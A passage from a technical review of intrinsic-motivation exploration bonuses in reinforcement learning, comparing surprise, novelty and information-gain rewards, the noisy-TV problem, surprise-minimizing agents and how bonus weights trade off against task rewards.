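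The fourth map was an empty room, where the bonuses made little difference to the score. On the fifth, FourRooms, all three uncorrected bonuses lowered the average return, the count bonus only slightly. This happened even though the agent's starting point and the goal change between episodes, which might be expected to make exploration useful. Agents with a bonus also didn't cover more of the map than the agent without one. The ICM and maximum-entropy agents spent much of their time searching the room they started in, while the agent without a bonus had learned to move on to the next room.

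To measure changes in behavior, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues counted how many of 5,000 steps each trained agent spent on each square. They added up the differences from the agent without a bonus over all squares and divided by the number of steps. A score of 0 means the two agents spent the same time on every square, and 2 means they had no squares in common. The number before each arrow is for the bonus alone, and the number after it is for the corrected bonus.

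| Difference from the agent without a bonus | Small key map | Empty room | FourRooms | Two-door map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The correction brought the agent closer to the one without a bonus in five of the twelve cases and moved it further away in seven. The average rose only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60.

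Some of the repairs were real. On the two-door map, the agent with the maximum-entropy bonus learned to go through the red door and then ignored the blue one. With the correction it opened both, though it moved erratically. In FourRooms, the corrected ICM agent went from room to room along much the same routes as the agent without a bonus. The correction also did damage. With it, only seven out of ten count agents learned the two-door map, compared with ten out of ten before, and in the FourRooms layout that the researchers examined closely, the corrected count agent hardly went near the goal. (The weight on the count bonus was also much lower in the corrected version on both of these maps, so the correction may not be the only cause.)

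A large difference can be an improvement. In the empty room, where every turn takes time, the agent without a bonus sometimes turned needlessly. The maximum-entropy agent scored 0.77 on the difference measure largely because it had learned a better route. There is also no figure for how much two agents trained without a bonus differ, so some of each score may be due to chance.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues probably trained their agents for a short time. Their paper gives the length as 20.48 million frames in one place and as 10 million and 2 million in others, but its settings of 1,000 rounds of 128 frames in 16 parallel copies of the game come to about 2 million. Kayal and colleagues, whose design the paper follows, trained for up to 40 million. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not train for long enough to benefit from a guarantee about optimal policies.

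Kayal and colleagues recommend the count bonus as the most consistent of the three at finding the task reward early, though this advice applies to small worlds. They also found that counting worked best when the agent received a compact description of the grid, but did much worse with images, where it is harder to decide which observations to treat as the same state.

### Plenty of surprise, little information

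The usual argument for a surprise bonus is that it makes the agent gather information the task will need. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs an environment where the bonus doesn't do this, even though no task competes with it and the agent maximizes it perfectly.

The environment is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In *inspection* mode, the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In *play* mode, the agent never gets that report, but the display stays on and shows digits and colors whenever the agent presses a button. The agent chooses the digits, and a fair coin determines the colors. The agent already knows this rule, so it can learn nothing from the display.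 The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record of one could replace the record of the other. An agent that has inspected can reconstruct what it would have seen in play mode by copying down when the alarm rang and tossing a coin for the colors. But an agent in play mode can't reconstruct the report it skipped, because after any finite silence the alarm might still ring later. In the worst case it can only guess, with an error of ½. By this standard, inspection is strictly the better way to explore.

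A surprisal bonus favors play mode. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, and that each further step of delay is half as likely as the one before. The first observation yields 2 bits of surprisal in either mode. The alarm then gives another 1 bit on average to an agent that has inspected, and 2 bits to one that hasn't. The dark display yields nothing, but the live one yields 1 bit at every reading because its color is random. After 100 readings, the agent in inspection mode has collected about 3 bits and the agent in play mode about 104.

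Viteri and colleagues prove that the Shannon and Square agents choose play mode at every discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent given a count bonus makes the same choice whenever it plans at least 64 steps ahead, because nearly every observation in inspection mode is the same. An agent rewarded for information gain instead chooses inspection mode at every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1. Over an infinite horizon without discounting, both modes yield a total of 2 bits of information gain, so the agent has no preference.

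Rewarding changes in belief can also fail. In another example, an agent has to learn four random bits. One option reveals all four at once, and the other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Suppose the reward for each observation is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities for the 16 possibilities. Learning all four bits at once moves the probability of the true answer from 1/16 to 1 and the others to 0, for a total of 1.875. Learning a single bit always scores 1, so learning three separately scores 3. An agent with this reward prefers the option that teaches it less, because the reward counts the changes at each step separately. Information gain ranks the options correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

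These results are about perfect maximizers in environments built to expose a weakness, and a trained agent may act differently or pick up extra information during training. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that have to learn as they go. They tested six intrinsic rewards, including surprisal, novelty and information gain, in small, randomly generated worlds, typically with 100 states and four rooms. In some worlds, one room sent the agent to a random neighboring state whatever action it took.

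Agents that maximized surprisal were good at discovering new states and building an accurate map, but once they had learned enough, they spent a large share of their time in the random room. Gruaz and colleagues also computed all six rewards for an agent that moved at random. While it was still learning its surroundings, the correlation between surprisal and information gain was at least 0.87. So surprisal is a good substitute for information gain early on but a poor one later. This supports Achiam and Sastry's hope that the agent will find the task reward before noise is the only thing left that surprises it.

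Agents given a bonus for information gain were best at finding a task reward that was there from the start. When the reward appeared without warning after 2,000 steps, agents given a bonus for novelty did best, because they kept revisiting every part of the world. An agent given a mixture of the two bonuses was close to the best in both cases.

### Distraction, delay and displacement

A surprise bonus can interfere with a task to different degrees. It can *distract* the agent, which still does the task but spends time on surprises. It can *delay* the agent, which learns the task later than it would have without the bonus. Or it can *displace* the task, so that the agent finishes training without learning something it would have learned from the task reward alone.

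Agents rewarded for surprise are often distracted from the task, as the agents dancing with skulls and the ICM agents in FourRooms were, but sometimes this hurts their performance only slightly. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tested ICM in chains of MiniGrid rooms. In the shortest chain, where PPO could find the goal without a bonus, the agent with ICM performed slightly worse than PPO alone at the end of training.

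In the same experiment, the agent became more distracted as the task grew. ICM kept rewarding it for turning around on the spot, and in longer chains of rooms it spent more of its training turning and less crossing rooms. ICM clearly helped with three and four rooms. With six, it lost nearly all of its advantage over PPO, which no longer reached the goal at all, so there was no success on the task for the distraction to displace. An exploration bonus could still work at that length, since the agent solved six rooms when the experimenters computed the ICM reward in a different way, designed to track learning progress.

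The television in the maze delayed the runs that eventually reached the goal. Only longer training could show whether it also delayed the other runs or replaced the goal as what the agent pursued.

The clearest case of displacement by a surprise bonus comes from the RND experiments. As a comparison, Burda and colleagues kept everything else in their agent the same but replaced the RND bonus with the error of a forward model. These are some of the average final scores:

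| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 3,426 |
| Forward prediction error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 3,371 |
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | 3,906 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for prediction error scored 84% less than the agent with no bonus. By the end of training, it was going back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, which stops agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. When the agent stood at the edge of a room, the forward model therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next. Because the two rooms look different, the model made a large error whether or not the agent crossed, and more training could not reduce that error. Most runs in the paper lasted nearly 2 billion frames, so too little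 training is unlikely to explain the low score.

The same bonus raised the score in Venture from 0 to 1,712 and made little difference in Gravitar. A bonus can therefore displace the task even without a television or another trap built for the purpose, but it usually doesn't. This happened where the agent could repeatedly produce a large, unpredictable change and could have scored well without a bonus.

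## Does changing the definition of surprise remove the problem?

The agent that went back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge kept earning a bonus for an error that training could not reduce. One remedy is to reward only surprise that the agent can reduce by learning. Another is to reward the agent for avoiding surprise. Both have worked well in experiments, but none of these bonuses depends on the task, which limits how much a better definition of surprise can help.

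### Subtracting the noise

The *aleatoric mapping agent* (AMA) of Mavor-Parker and colleagues has a prediction network with two outputs. One is a forecast ŝ of the next observation, and the other, σ̂², is an estimate of how large the forecast's squared error will be. The bonus is the difference:

bonus = (s′ − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

The factor η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. After many flips of a fair coin, the squared error and the predicted noise are both 0.25 on every flip, so the bonus is zero when η = 1.

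The noise estimate comes from past prediction errors, some of which would have disappeared with more training. If the network counts those errors as noise, the bonus vanishes while there is still something to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation between noise and learnable error, and that the estimate is less reliable in unfamiliar states, which the agent is supposed to explore.

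In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) subtract the error that will remain after training from the current prediction error. They start from an ideal reward for each update of the world model: the total reduction in prediction error over everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this at every step would be too slow, but if rewards are not discounted, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one observation is 8 when the agent first makes it, then 5, 3 and 2 after later updates. The reductions of 3, 2 and 1 add up to 6, which is the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore receive the whole sum at once, as the current error minus the final error.

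Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that remain just after each update. For the coin of unknown bias, a perfect critic would subtract 0.09 and leave only the reducible part of the error. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. Its mistakes also tend to correct themselves. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus there stays high, the agent keeps returning, and the extra data raises the estimate.

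### Measuring what the agent has learned

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in prediction, but comparing errors before and after learning is unreliable when the comparison rests on one noisy observation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) replaces the "before" error with an average. In its method, *Learning Progress Monitoring*, a second network learns the previous model's typical error in a given situation. The bonus is that typical error minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. For a fair coin, the two are equal on average, so the bonus averages zero.

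Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least proportional to information gain and is zero exactly when information gain is zero. This rules out a lasting bonus for pure noise, but the bonus may still rank two learnable things in a different order than information gain does.

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) approximates information gain more directly. Its model summarizes each outcome in a hidden variable z, and the bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probability distributions for z before and after the agent sees the next state. This takes much less computation than VIME, an older method that tracks a probability distribution over all the network's parameters.

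However, z describes the latest outcome, not the rules of the world. If z recorded how each fair coin landed, the model's distribution would move from 50–50 to certainty on every flip, and the bonus would stay at 1 bit. Training discourages this by penalizing differences between the distributions before and after each outcome, so z should keep only the details that are worth the penalty. The method's resistance to noise therefore depends on training as well as the definition.

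*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) rewards the *novelty* of a surprise and doesn't try to separate noise from ignorance. The agent keeps the whole pattern of each prediction error, while most methods keep only its size. One memory stores the patterns from the current episode, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, learns patterns that recur across episodes. The bonus is the autoencoder's error, so even a large surprise earns little if the agent has often been wrong in the same way before.

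The last of the six methods is *Conditional Information Gain*, from Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*. It uses five prediction networks that start from different random settings and train on the same data. Where data is scarce, their forecasts differ. After enough flips of a fair coin, they all forecast a 0.5 chance of heads, so the disagreement disappears even though the flips are still random. An earlier method, Plan2Explore, uses this disagreement as its bonus. Conditional Information Gain uses it too, but subtracts what the agent would already learn from earlier steps in the same plan.

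For example, suppose the disagreement at a step is 4 and the estimated noise is 1. The step on its own scores ln(4 + 1) = 1.61. If an earlier step in the plan would expose the same disagreement, the later step scores ln(4 + 1 − 4²/5) = 0.59. A step with no disagreement scores ln 1 = 0. A plan to visit two unexplored corridors therefore scores higher than a plan to visit one of them twice.

### When the agent holds the remote control

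Noise distracts an agent most when the agent can produce it at will, as with the television in the maze. Hou and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited during training. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

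| Bonus | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with agent-triggered noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT (distance from earlier states in the episode) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME (a learned distance between states) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |

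Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but its lead over model disagreement is small for an experiment with five runs per method and a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Without noise, four of the other bonuses explored more than it did. With noise, AMA lost 60% of its coverage, although Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found it almost unaffected by agent-triggered noise in MiniGrid. So a bonus that resists noise in one environment may not resist it in another.

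Mazzaglia and colleagues ran a similar test of their method, latent Bayesian surprise, with an extra control that changed a single random number in the observation. Their agent's coverage fell from 92% to 82% when using the control froze the car, and to 87% when the car kept rolling without power. ICM's coverage fell from 92% to 29% with the car frozen and to 17% with it rolling. Hou and colleagues didn't include latent Bayesian surprise in their comparison, so it isn't clear whether their method is better.

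Hou and colleagues also used a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states and no task. When standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,340 states, the most of any method. It also reached the most states, 1,434, when one wall flickered with static. Without noise, EDT reached the most, 1,276, and Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269, judging from the reported averages. Learning Progress Monitoring apparently explored more with noise than without it, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance. Its average over the three conditions was 7.6% above that of the next-best method.

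In three Atari games, the agents also received the game score as a task reward, and standing idle again brought up a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six comparisons, and the noise lowered its score by less than 5% in each game. EME was the strongest method in ordinary Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero with noise. The baselines were other bonuses, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of these agents did better than they would have without a bonus.

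Bhaskara and Wang tested an agent on a 30 × 30 grid divided into two halves. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while squares in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the random side and had no task and no remote control. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well its world model predicted the fixed patterns.

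| Reward | Error on the fixed half (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The critic was almost as useful as knowing the true noise level. Its estimate for the random squares came within 5% of the correct value after about 400 steps. Rewarding one-step improvement was worse than moving at random. Random movement is a strong baseline in an open grid because the agent soon drifts into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in a larger environment.

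Joseph and colleagues used twelve tasks, five of which had noise that the agent triggered. In two of the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the action for dropping an object also changed the floor's colors. The agents never received a task reward, and the researchers counted how often the agents completed the MiniGrid tasks by accident. With noise, RND, ICM and three other methods almost never completed them. Only Plan2Explore and Conditional Information Gain kept succeeding, and Conditional Information Gain succeeded more often than Plan2Explore on all three noisy MiniGrid tasks.

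Conditional Information Gain had the best average over the twelve tasks but wasn't the best on every task. In one maze without noise, a method called APT, which rewards agents for spreading out over many states, succeeded about twice as often. In a noisy button puzzle, a simple product of Plan2Explore's bonus and a bonus for novelty within the episode did best. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for that last result.

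Le and colleagues also measured how well an agent did the task without a bonus, which the other tests with agent-triggered noise left out. Their agent searched a 3D maze for a red box and carried the television with it, so it could watch static at any time. PPO with no bonus averaged a return of about 0.85. RND with the surprise memory averaged 0.9 and was the only bonus method to do better than PPO alone. The memory reduced the television's attraction enough for the agent to do the task, but static still earned the agent a larger bonus than walls or the red box did.

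### Better exploration, lower scores

In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes robbing banks and can drop dynamite. Leaving a maze and coming back puts the banks in new, random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ICM agent with no task reward kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or the banks' new locations. New banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, so the agent also scored highly by accident. When the researchers subtracted the predicted noise from its reward, the agent explored more of the maze but scored worse.

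This result shows that escaping from noise can lower task performance if the points are where the noise is. It isn't a case of a bonus displacing a task, because neither agent was trying to score.

Another experiment by Le and colleagues is a better test. Agents had to cross a MiniGrid room containing lava. PPO learned this well from the task reward alone, with an average return of 78, where reaching the goal is worth 100. The researchers then added four bonuses, each with and without the surprise memory.

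| Bonus | Without surprise memory | With surprise memory |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 25.0 | 71.1 |
| ICM | 56.2 | 84.6 |
| NGU (episodic novelty combined with RND) | 42.2 | 69.5 |
| Autoencoder error | 29.0 | 70.9 |

The memory helped in every case, but three of the four agents that had it still did worse than the agent with no bonus. Le and colleagues think the original bonuses drew agents toward the lava because the states near it were vivid and hard to predict. If so, the problem was that the surprising states were dangerous, rather than noisy.

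PPO alone scored zero on a task that required fetching a key to open a door. Adding the memory raised the best result to 91. So, like the older bonuses, this kind of bonus can be essential on one task and a handicap on another.

### A library beside the exit

Suppose someone builds a perfect bonus, one that rewards only information gain, and the four-move maze has a library on the last square before the exit. Each book reveals whether one fixed statement is true or false, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. No book contains information about the maze or the other books. Reading a book takes one move and yields 1 bit of information the first time and none after that.

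Let the weight of the bonus be 0.2 and the discount factor 0.9. From the library, an agent that leaves at once gets a return of 1. An agent that reads n books and then leaves gets

0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.9ⁿ = 2 − 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 1.1 for one book and 1.65 for ten, and it keeps rising with each further book, so the best policy is to read every book first. If there are 100 books, reading them all first shrinks the discounted task reward from 1 to about 0.00003. The maze has no noise, and the agent learns something on every move. The Kullback–Leibler agent, which maximizes only information, would read all the books too.

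A book could contain a transcript of a thousand coin flips. Neither watching the flips nor reading the transcript would help the agent get out of the maze. Watching the flips would yield no information gain, but reading the transcript would yield 1,000 bits, because the text is a fixed part of the world that the agent didn't know.

Unlike noise, a library stops surprising an agent once it has read all the books. If the agent remembers what it read, it will ignore the library on its next attempt, so a small library wastes only one episode. But a library with more books than the agent can read during training will trap it as effectively as a noisy television. Realistic environments are full of useless details that an agent could learn, such as the position of every stone on a path.

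A practical bonus might work differently in the library. The first look at any book is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so a network that generalizes across books could come to treat all unread books as noise. The bonus would then disappear and the agent would leave, but it would also ignore a book containing a map of a maze it hadn't yet solved. A bonus can favor the map over the coin flips only if it takes the task into account, and none of the six methods does.

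### Rewarding the expected

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did the opposite and trained agents to avoid surprise. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". The agent fits a simple probability model p to the states it has visited so far in the current episode, and its reward for the next state s is

r = log p(s)

This reward is surprisal with the sign reversed. If the model treats each cell of a Tetris board separately, and a cell was empty on nine of the last ten boards, that cell contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward when empty and ln 0.1 = −2.30 when filled. The agent does best by keeping the board as empty as it has been, which means clearing rows.

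The agent also receives the model's current settings as an input, so it can account for how its actions will change what counts as normal under the model. The agent may therefore accept some surprise now to have less later.

In Tetris, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing games after 3,000 rounds of training. It did about as well as an agent trained on the task reward. The ICM and RND agents produced increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, where novelty-seeking agents again got worse with training.

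Berseth and colleagues put a simulated humanoid in precarious positions. At the edge of a cliff, the SMiRL agent learned to brace itself against the ground. On a pedestal, it kept its balance while the simulator pushed it and threw objects at it. The novelty-seeking agents jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal because they could fall in many different ways.

The SMiRL agent didn't learn to walk well on a treadmill until the researchers added a novelty bonus. The two objectives can work together because SMiRL minimizes surprise within one episode, while the novelty bonus compares a state with all of the agent's experience. An agent can try something new in each episode to find less surprising behavior for later ones.

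Berseth and colleagues added SMiRL's reward to the task reward, giving the two roughly equal size. In Tetris and the easier Doom scenario, this sped up learning, while novelty bonuses generally made performance significantly worse. In the harder Doom scenario and a walking task, SMiRL sped up learning substantially and reduced deaths and falls.

But in all four tasks, success largely meant staying alive or upright, and dying or falling is surprising to an agent that has done neither. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to help only when the task rewards avoiding unpredictable situations. The designer can also put part of the task into the model. When the model started with eight recordings of walking, the humanoid learned to walk even faster, because walking counted as normal from the beginning.

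### The dark room

The standard objection to minimizing surprise is that the agent will find a dark room, where nothing ever happens, and stay there. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in a simple maze with fixed walls and a goal. Nothing moved except the agent, so an agent trained to minimize surprise learned to stand still. An agent trained to maximize surprise found the goal.

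Berseth and colleagues reply that many environments don't have a dark room that an agent can walk into. In an *unstable* environment, surprising things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling, and the board soon fills up if the player does nothing. The agent can keep its surroundings predictable only by acting, which may require skill. They argue that the real world is more like this than most video games are.

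They also propose a way to measure instability using entropy, which here means how varied the agent's states are. They subtract a randomly acting agent's entropy from SMiRL's and from RND's, then add the two differences. In Tetris, RND raised entropy by only 1.5 and SMiRL lowered it by 11.9, for a total of −10.4. The game is already so chaotic that an agent can add little disorder but remove a lot. In the Atari game Berzerk, RND raised entropy by 17.2 and SMiRL lowered it by 2.9, for a total of +14.3. Most Atari games did not have a clearly negative total, and Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to play most of them poorly.

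So the reply limits the objection to certain environments but doesn't refute it. Even in an unstable world, the agent may be working toward a dark room. In another of Berseth and colleagues' environments, enemies chase the agent through a house with one room they can't enter. With a count bonus, SMiRL learned to search for the doors, although finding them increased surprise at first. Once inside the room, the agent had no reason to leave. If its task had been to fetch something from the rest of the house, it would not have done it.

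What an agent finds surprising also depends heavily on what it can perceive, as Berseth and colleagues note. An agent that could switch off its own camera could avoid visual surprise anywhere, just as it could by staying in a dark room.

### Agents that do both

If seeking surprise works in calm environments and avoiding it works in chaotic ones, an agent could combine the two. *Adversarial Surprise*, which Fickinger and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this through a game in which two players take turns of fixed length. One seeks surprising situations and the other tries to restore order. In principle this prevents both failures, since the first player won't stay in a dark room and the second has a reason to turn away from a noisy television. Hugessen and colleagues point out that training two opponents against each other tends to be unstable, and that the fixed schedule can't adapt to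 the environment. They didn't test the method, so their experiments don't show how its task scores compare with those of their own agent.

Their alternative is a single agent that chooses at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. It makes the choice with a *multi-armed bandit*, an algorithm for finding the best of several options by trying them and keeping track of the results. The bandit needs a score for each episode, and since there is no task reward, Hugessen and colleagues use the agent's influence on entropy:

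score = |H_agent − H_random| / H_random

H_agent is the entropy of the states in that episode, and H_random is the average entropy for an agent that acts at random. Suppose the entropy is 10 under random behavior, 14 when the agent seeks surprise, and 9 when it avoids surprise. Seeking surprise then scores 0.4 and avoiding it scores 0.1, so the bandit will mostly choose to seek surprise. The rationale is that a random agent controls nothing, so a large difference in either direction is a sign of control.

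The bandit agent consistently found the goal in the maze with fixed walls, as did the agent that always sought surprise. Hugessen and colleagues also built an environment called Butterflies, where butterflies fly around at random and the task is to catch them. The surprise-avoiding agent did this task because each butterfly it caught removed a source of disorder, while the surprise-seeking agent kept away from the butterflies.

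On a large Butterflies map, avoiding surprise changed the entropy more than seeking it did, so the score was higher for the objective that also suited the task. On a small map, the two objectives changed the entropy by about the same amount, so the score gave the bandit little basis for choosing the right one. Hugessen and colleagues report skillful behavior in only some of the standard benchmark games they tried.

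The bandit picks the useful objective only when the task requires the agent to change surprise in the direction it can control most. Suppose Hugessen and colleagues had used the large Butterflies map for a conservation task, in which the agent loses a point for each butterfly it catches. The butterflies would move the same way and the entropy scores would be identical, so the bandit would still choose to minimize surprise, and the agent would keep catching butterflies.

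## When does a surprise bonus outweigh the task?

The agent in the library read every book because its bonus had a weight of 0.2. At any weight below 0.1, its best policy would have been to leave without opening a book. A designer who knows the maze can therefore calculate a safe weight, but most designers lack that knowledge.

### A television and an exit

Suppose an agent stands beside a noisy television, ten squares from an exit. If it walks to the exit, it steps through on its eleventh move, receives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. If it stays to watch the television, it receives a surprise bonus that averages β per move. The discount factor is 0.99.

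- Walking is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.
- Watching forever is worth β × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100β.

Watching is worth more than walking once β exceeds about 0.009, so a bonus of less than a hundredth of the task reward is enough to keep the agent from ever leaving. Watching for n moves and then walking is worth 100β + 0.99ⁿ × (0.904 − 100β). This value is highest at n = 0 when β is below the threshold and keeps rising with n when β is above it, so the best choice is either to walk immediately or to watch forever.

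For an exit d squares away, the threshold is (1 − γ)γᵈ:

| Discount factor | Exit 10 squares away | Exit 100 squares away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 0.0090 | 0.0037 |
| 0.999 | 0.00099 | 0.00090 |

A higher discount factor raises the value of both reaching the exit and watching the television forever. When the exit is near, the increase is larger for the television. But when the exit is far away, an agent with a low discount factor hardly values it, so almost any bonus outweighs it.

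Stopping the episode after 100 moves helps, because watching throughout is then worth only 63.4β. The threshold rises to about 0.014 if the agent must choose at the start between watching for the whole episode and walking to the exit at once. If it can switch at any time and knows how many moves remain, then at any β between 0.009 and about 0.086 it does best to watch for 89 moves and leave just in time to reach the exit. Above that range it skips the exit, because the last eleven moves of television are worth more.

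The threshold is also 0.086 if there is no time limit and the exit returns the agent to its starting square, where it can earn the reward again. A much smaller bonus can outweigh a task that gives its reward once and ends the episode, because an agent that finishes the task loses all the bonuses it could still have collected.

This simplified example assumes that the agent starts beside the television, earns no bonus while walking, and already knows how much reward each option gives. A learner that has never reached the exit estimates its value at zero, so it prefers any positive bonus.

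Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used the same arithmetic to check that a distracting reward was harmless. Their agents had to find an invisible path to a goal, and each wrong step sent them back to the start. They earned 1 for reaching the goal and about 0.0008 for stepping on a tile they had already visited. With a discount factor of 0.995, collecting the distracting reward forever would be worth 0.156. Even reaching the goal on the last of the 128 allowed moves would be worth 0.53, so the best policy was still to head for the goal.

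Trained agents with five different kinds of memory network succeeded in 14–20% of test episodes without an exploration bonus, and in only 2–7% with the distracting reward. The agents received this reward for familiarity rather than surprise, but the threshold applies to any small reward that an agent can keep collecting.

### When the surprise wears off

If the television is replaced with a machine that the agent can learn to predict, the first look earns a bonus of β, and each later look earns half as much as the one before. Looking once more delays the exit by one move, which loses the agent 1% of 0.904, or about 0.009. The agent should therefore keep looking as long as the next look earns more than that.

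With β = 0.1, the looks give bonuses of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625. Only the first four are worth the delay, so the agent leaves after four looks, and the discounted task reward falls from 0.904 to 0.869. At the same β, the agent would never leave a noisy television. Fading surprise delays the goal here but doesn't replace it, and doubling β adds only one more look.

Halving is fast, however. The usual count bonus, β/√N, fades much more slowly:

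| β | Looks if surprise halves | Task reward lost | Looks if surprise falls as 1/√N | Task reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4% | 122 | 71% |
| 1 | 7 | 7% | 12,226 | nearly all |
| 10 | 11 | 10% | about 1.2 million | nearly all |

The halving bonuses add up to at most 2β, however long the agent looks. The sum of 1/√N grows without limit, even though each term shrinks toward zero. Viteri and colleagues found that, without discounting, a count bonus in their alarm environment gives every policy an infinite total and a long-run average of zero. Adding up such a bonus over unlimited time would therefore outweigh any one-off task reward, while averaging it would make the bonus irrelevant.

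The total delay also depends on whether the bonus resets between episodes. As with the library, an agent that remembers the machine will ignore it in the next episode. If the bonus resets, as some bonuses do by design, the agent is delayed by the same four moves in every episode.

The safe weight for the surprise bonus depends on the length of the episode, the discount factor, the distance to the goal and how fast surprise fades. The designer sets the discount factor and often the time limit. But the distance to the goal is usually unknown until an agent has reached it, and the rate of fading depends on how quickly a neural network learns things it hasn't yet seen.

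### Normalizing the bonus and choosing β

Designers first put the bonus on a standard scale, because raw prediction errors can be thousands of times larger in one game than in another and change during training. For RND, Burda and colleagues divided each bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which are the discounted sums of the bonuses. The designer then multiplies the scaled bonus by a β chosen by hand.

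Exploration bonuses seem to need some form of scaling. *RLeXplore* (2024) compared dividing the bonus by its running standard deviation, rescaling it using the smallest and largest bonuses, and leaving it unscaled. Almost all the bonuses it tested failed to produce exploration without scaling. Dividing by the running standard deviation is the default, but in Super Mario Bros., rescaling with the smallest and largest values gave better and steadier results for most bonuses.

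Normalizing the bonus can also undo some of its fading. If the running estimate of the bonus's scale closely follows recent bonuses and they all shrink by half, the estimate shrinks by half too, and the agent receives the same bonus as before. Averaging over all of training avoids most of this, but then early bonuses determine the scale for a long time.

Another approach is to build the threshold into the scaling. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) set the reward for completing the task at three times r/(1 − γ), where r is the running average of the normalized bonus. Completing the task is then worth three times as much as an endless stream of average bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both rewards, the task reward would outweigh that stream when the exit is up to 109 squares away. But a noisy television gives larger bonuses than average, and if they are over 2.7 times the average,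 they outweigh the task reward even when the exit is only ten squares away.

Most designers choose β by trying several values or copying one from an earlier paper. Malegaonkar and colleagues list published values from 0.000003 to 100, though many apply to bonuses measured on different scales. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tuned four bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge with the same underlying agent. The best β was 0.00005 for RND and 0.1 for one of the pseudo-count bonuses.

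Even for a single bonus, the right weight varies with the task. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* worked out what weight would make the RND bonus about as large as the task reward in six Atari games. It was 5 in Venture and 388 in Enduro. Balancing the two rewards this way substantially improved RND's score in James Bond but lowered it in Yars' Revenge. In James Bond, an agent whose bonus exceeded the task reward also did better than one whose bonus was far smaller, the opposite of what the television example would suggest. Because no single setting helped consistently, the paper proposes adjusting the weight automatically.

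A constant bonus weight β may be wrong even within one task, because an agent needs exploration most before it has found the reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that designers can shrink β over time, but then they must also choose a schedule.

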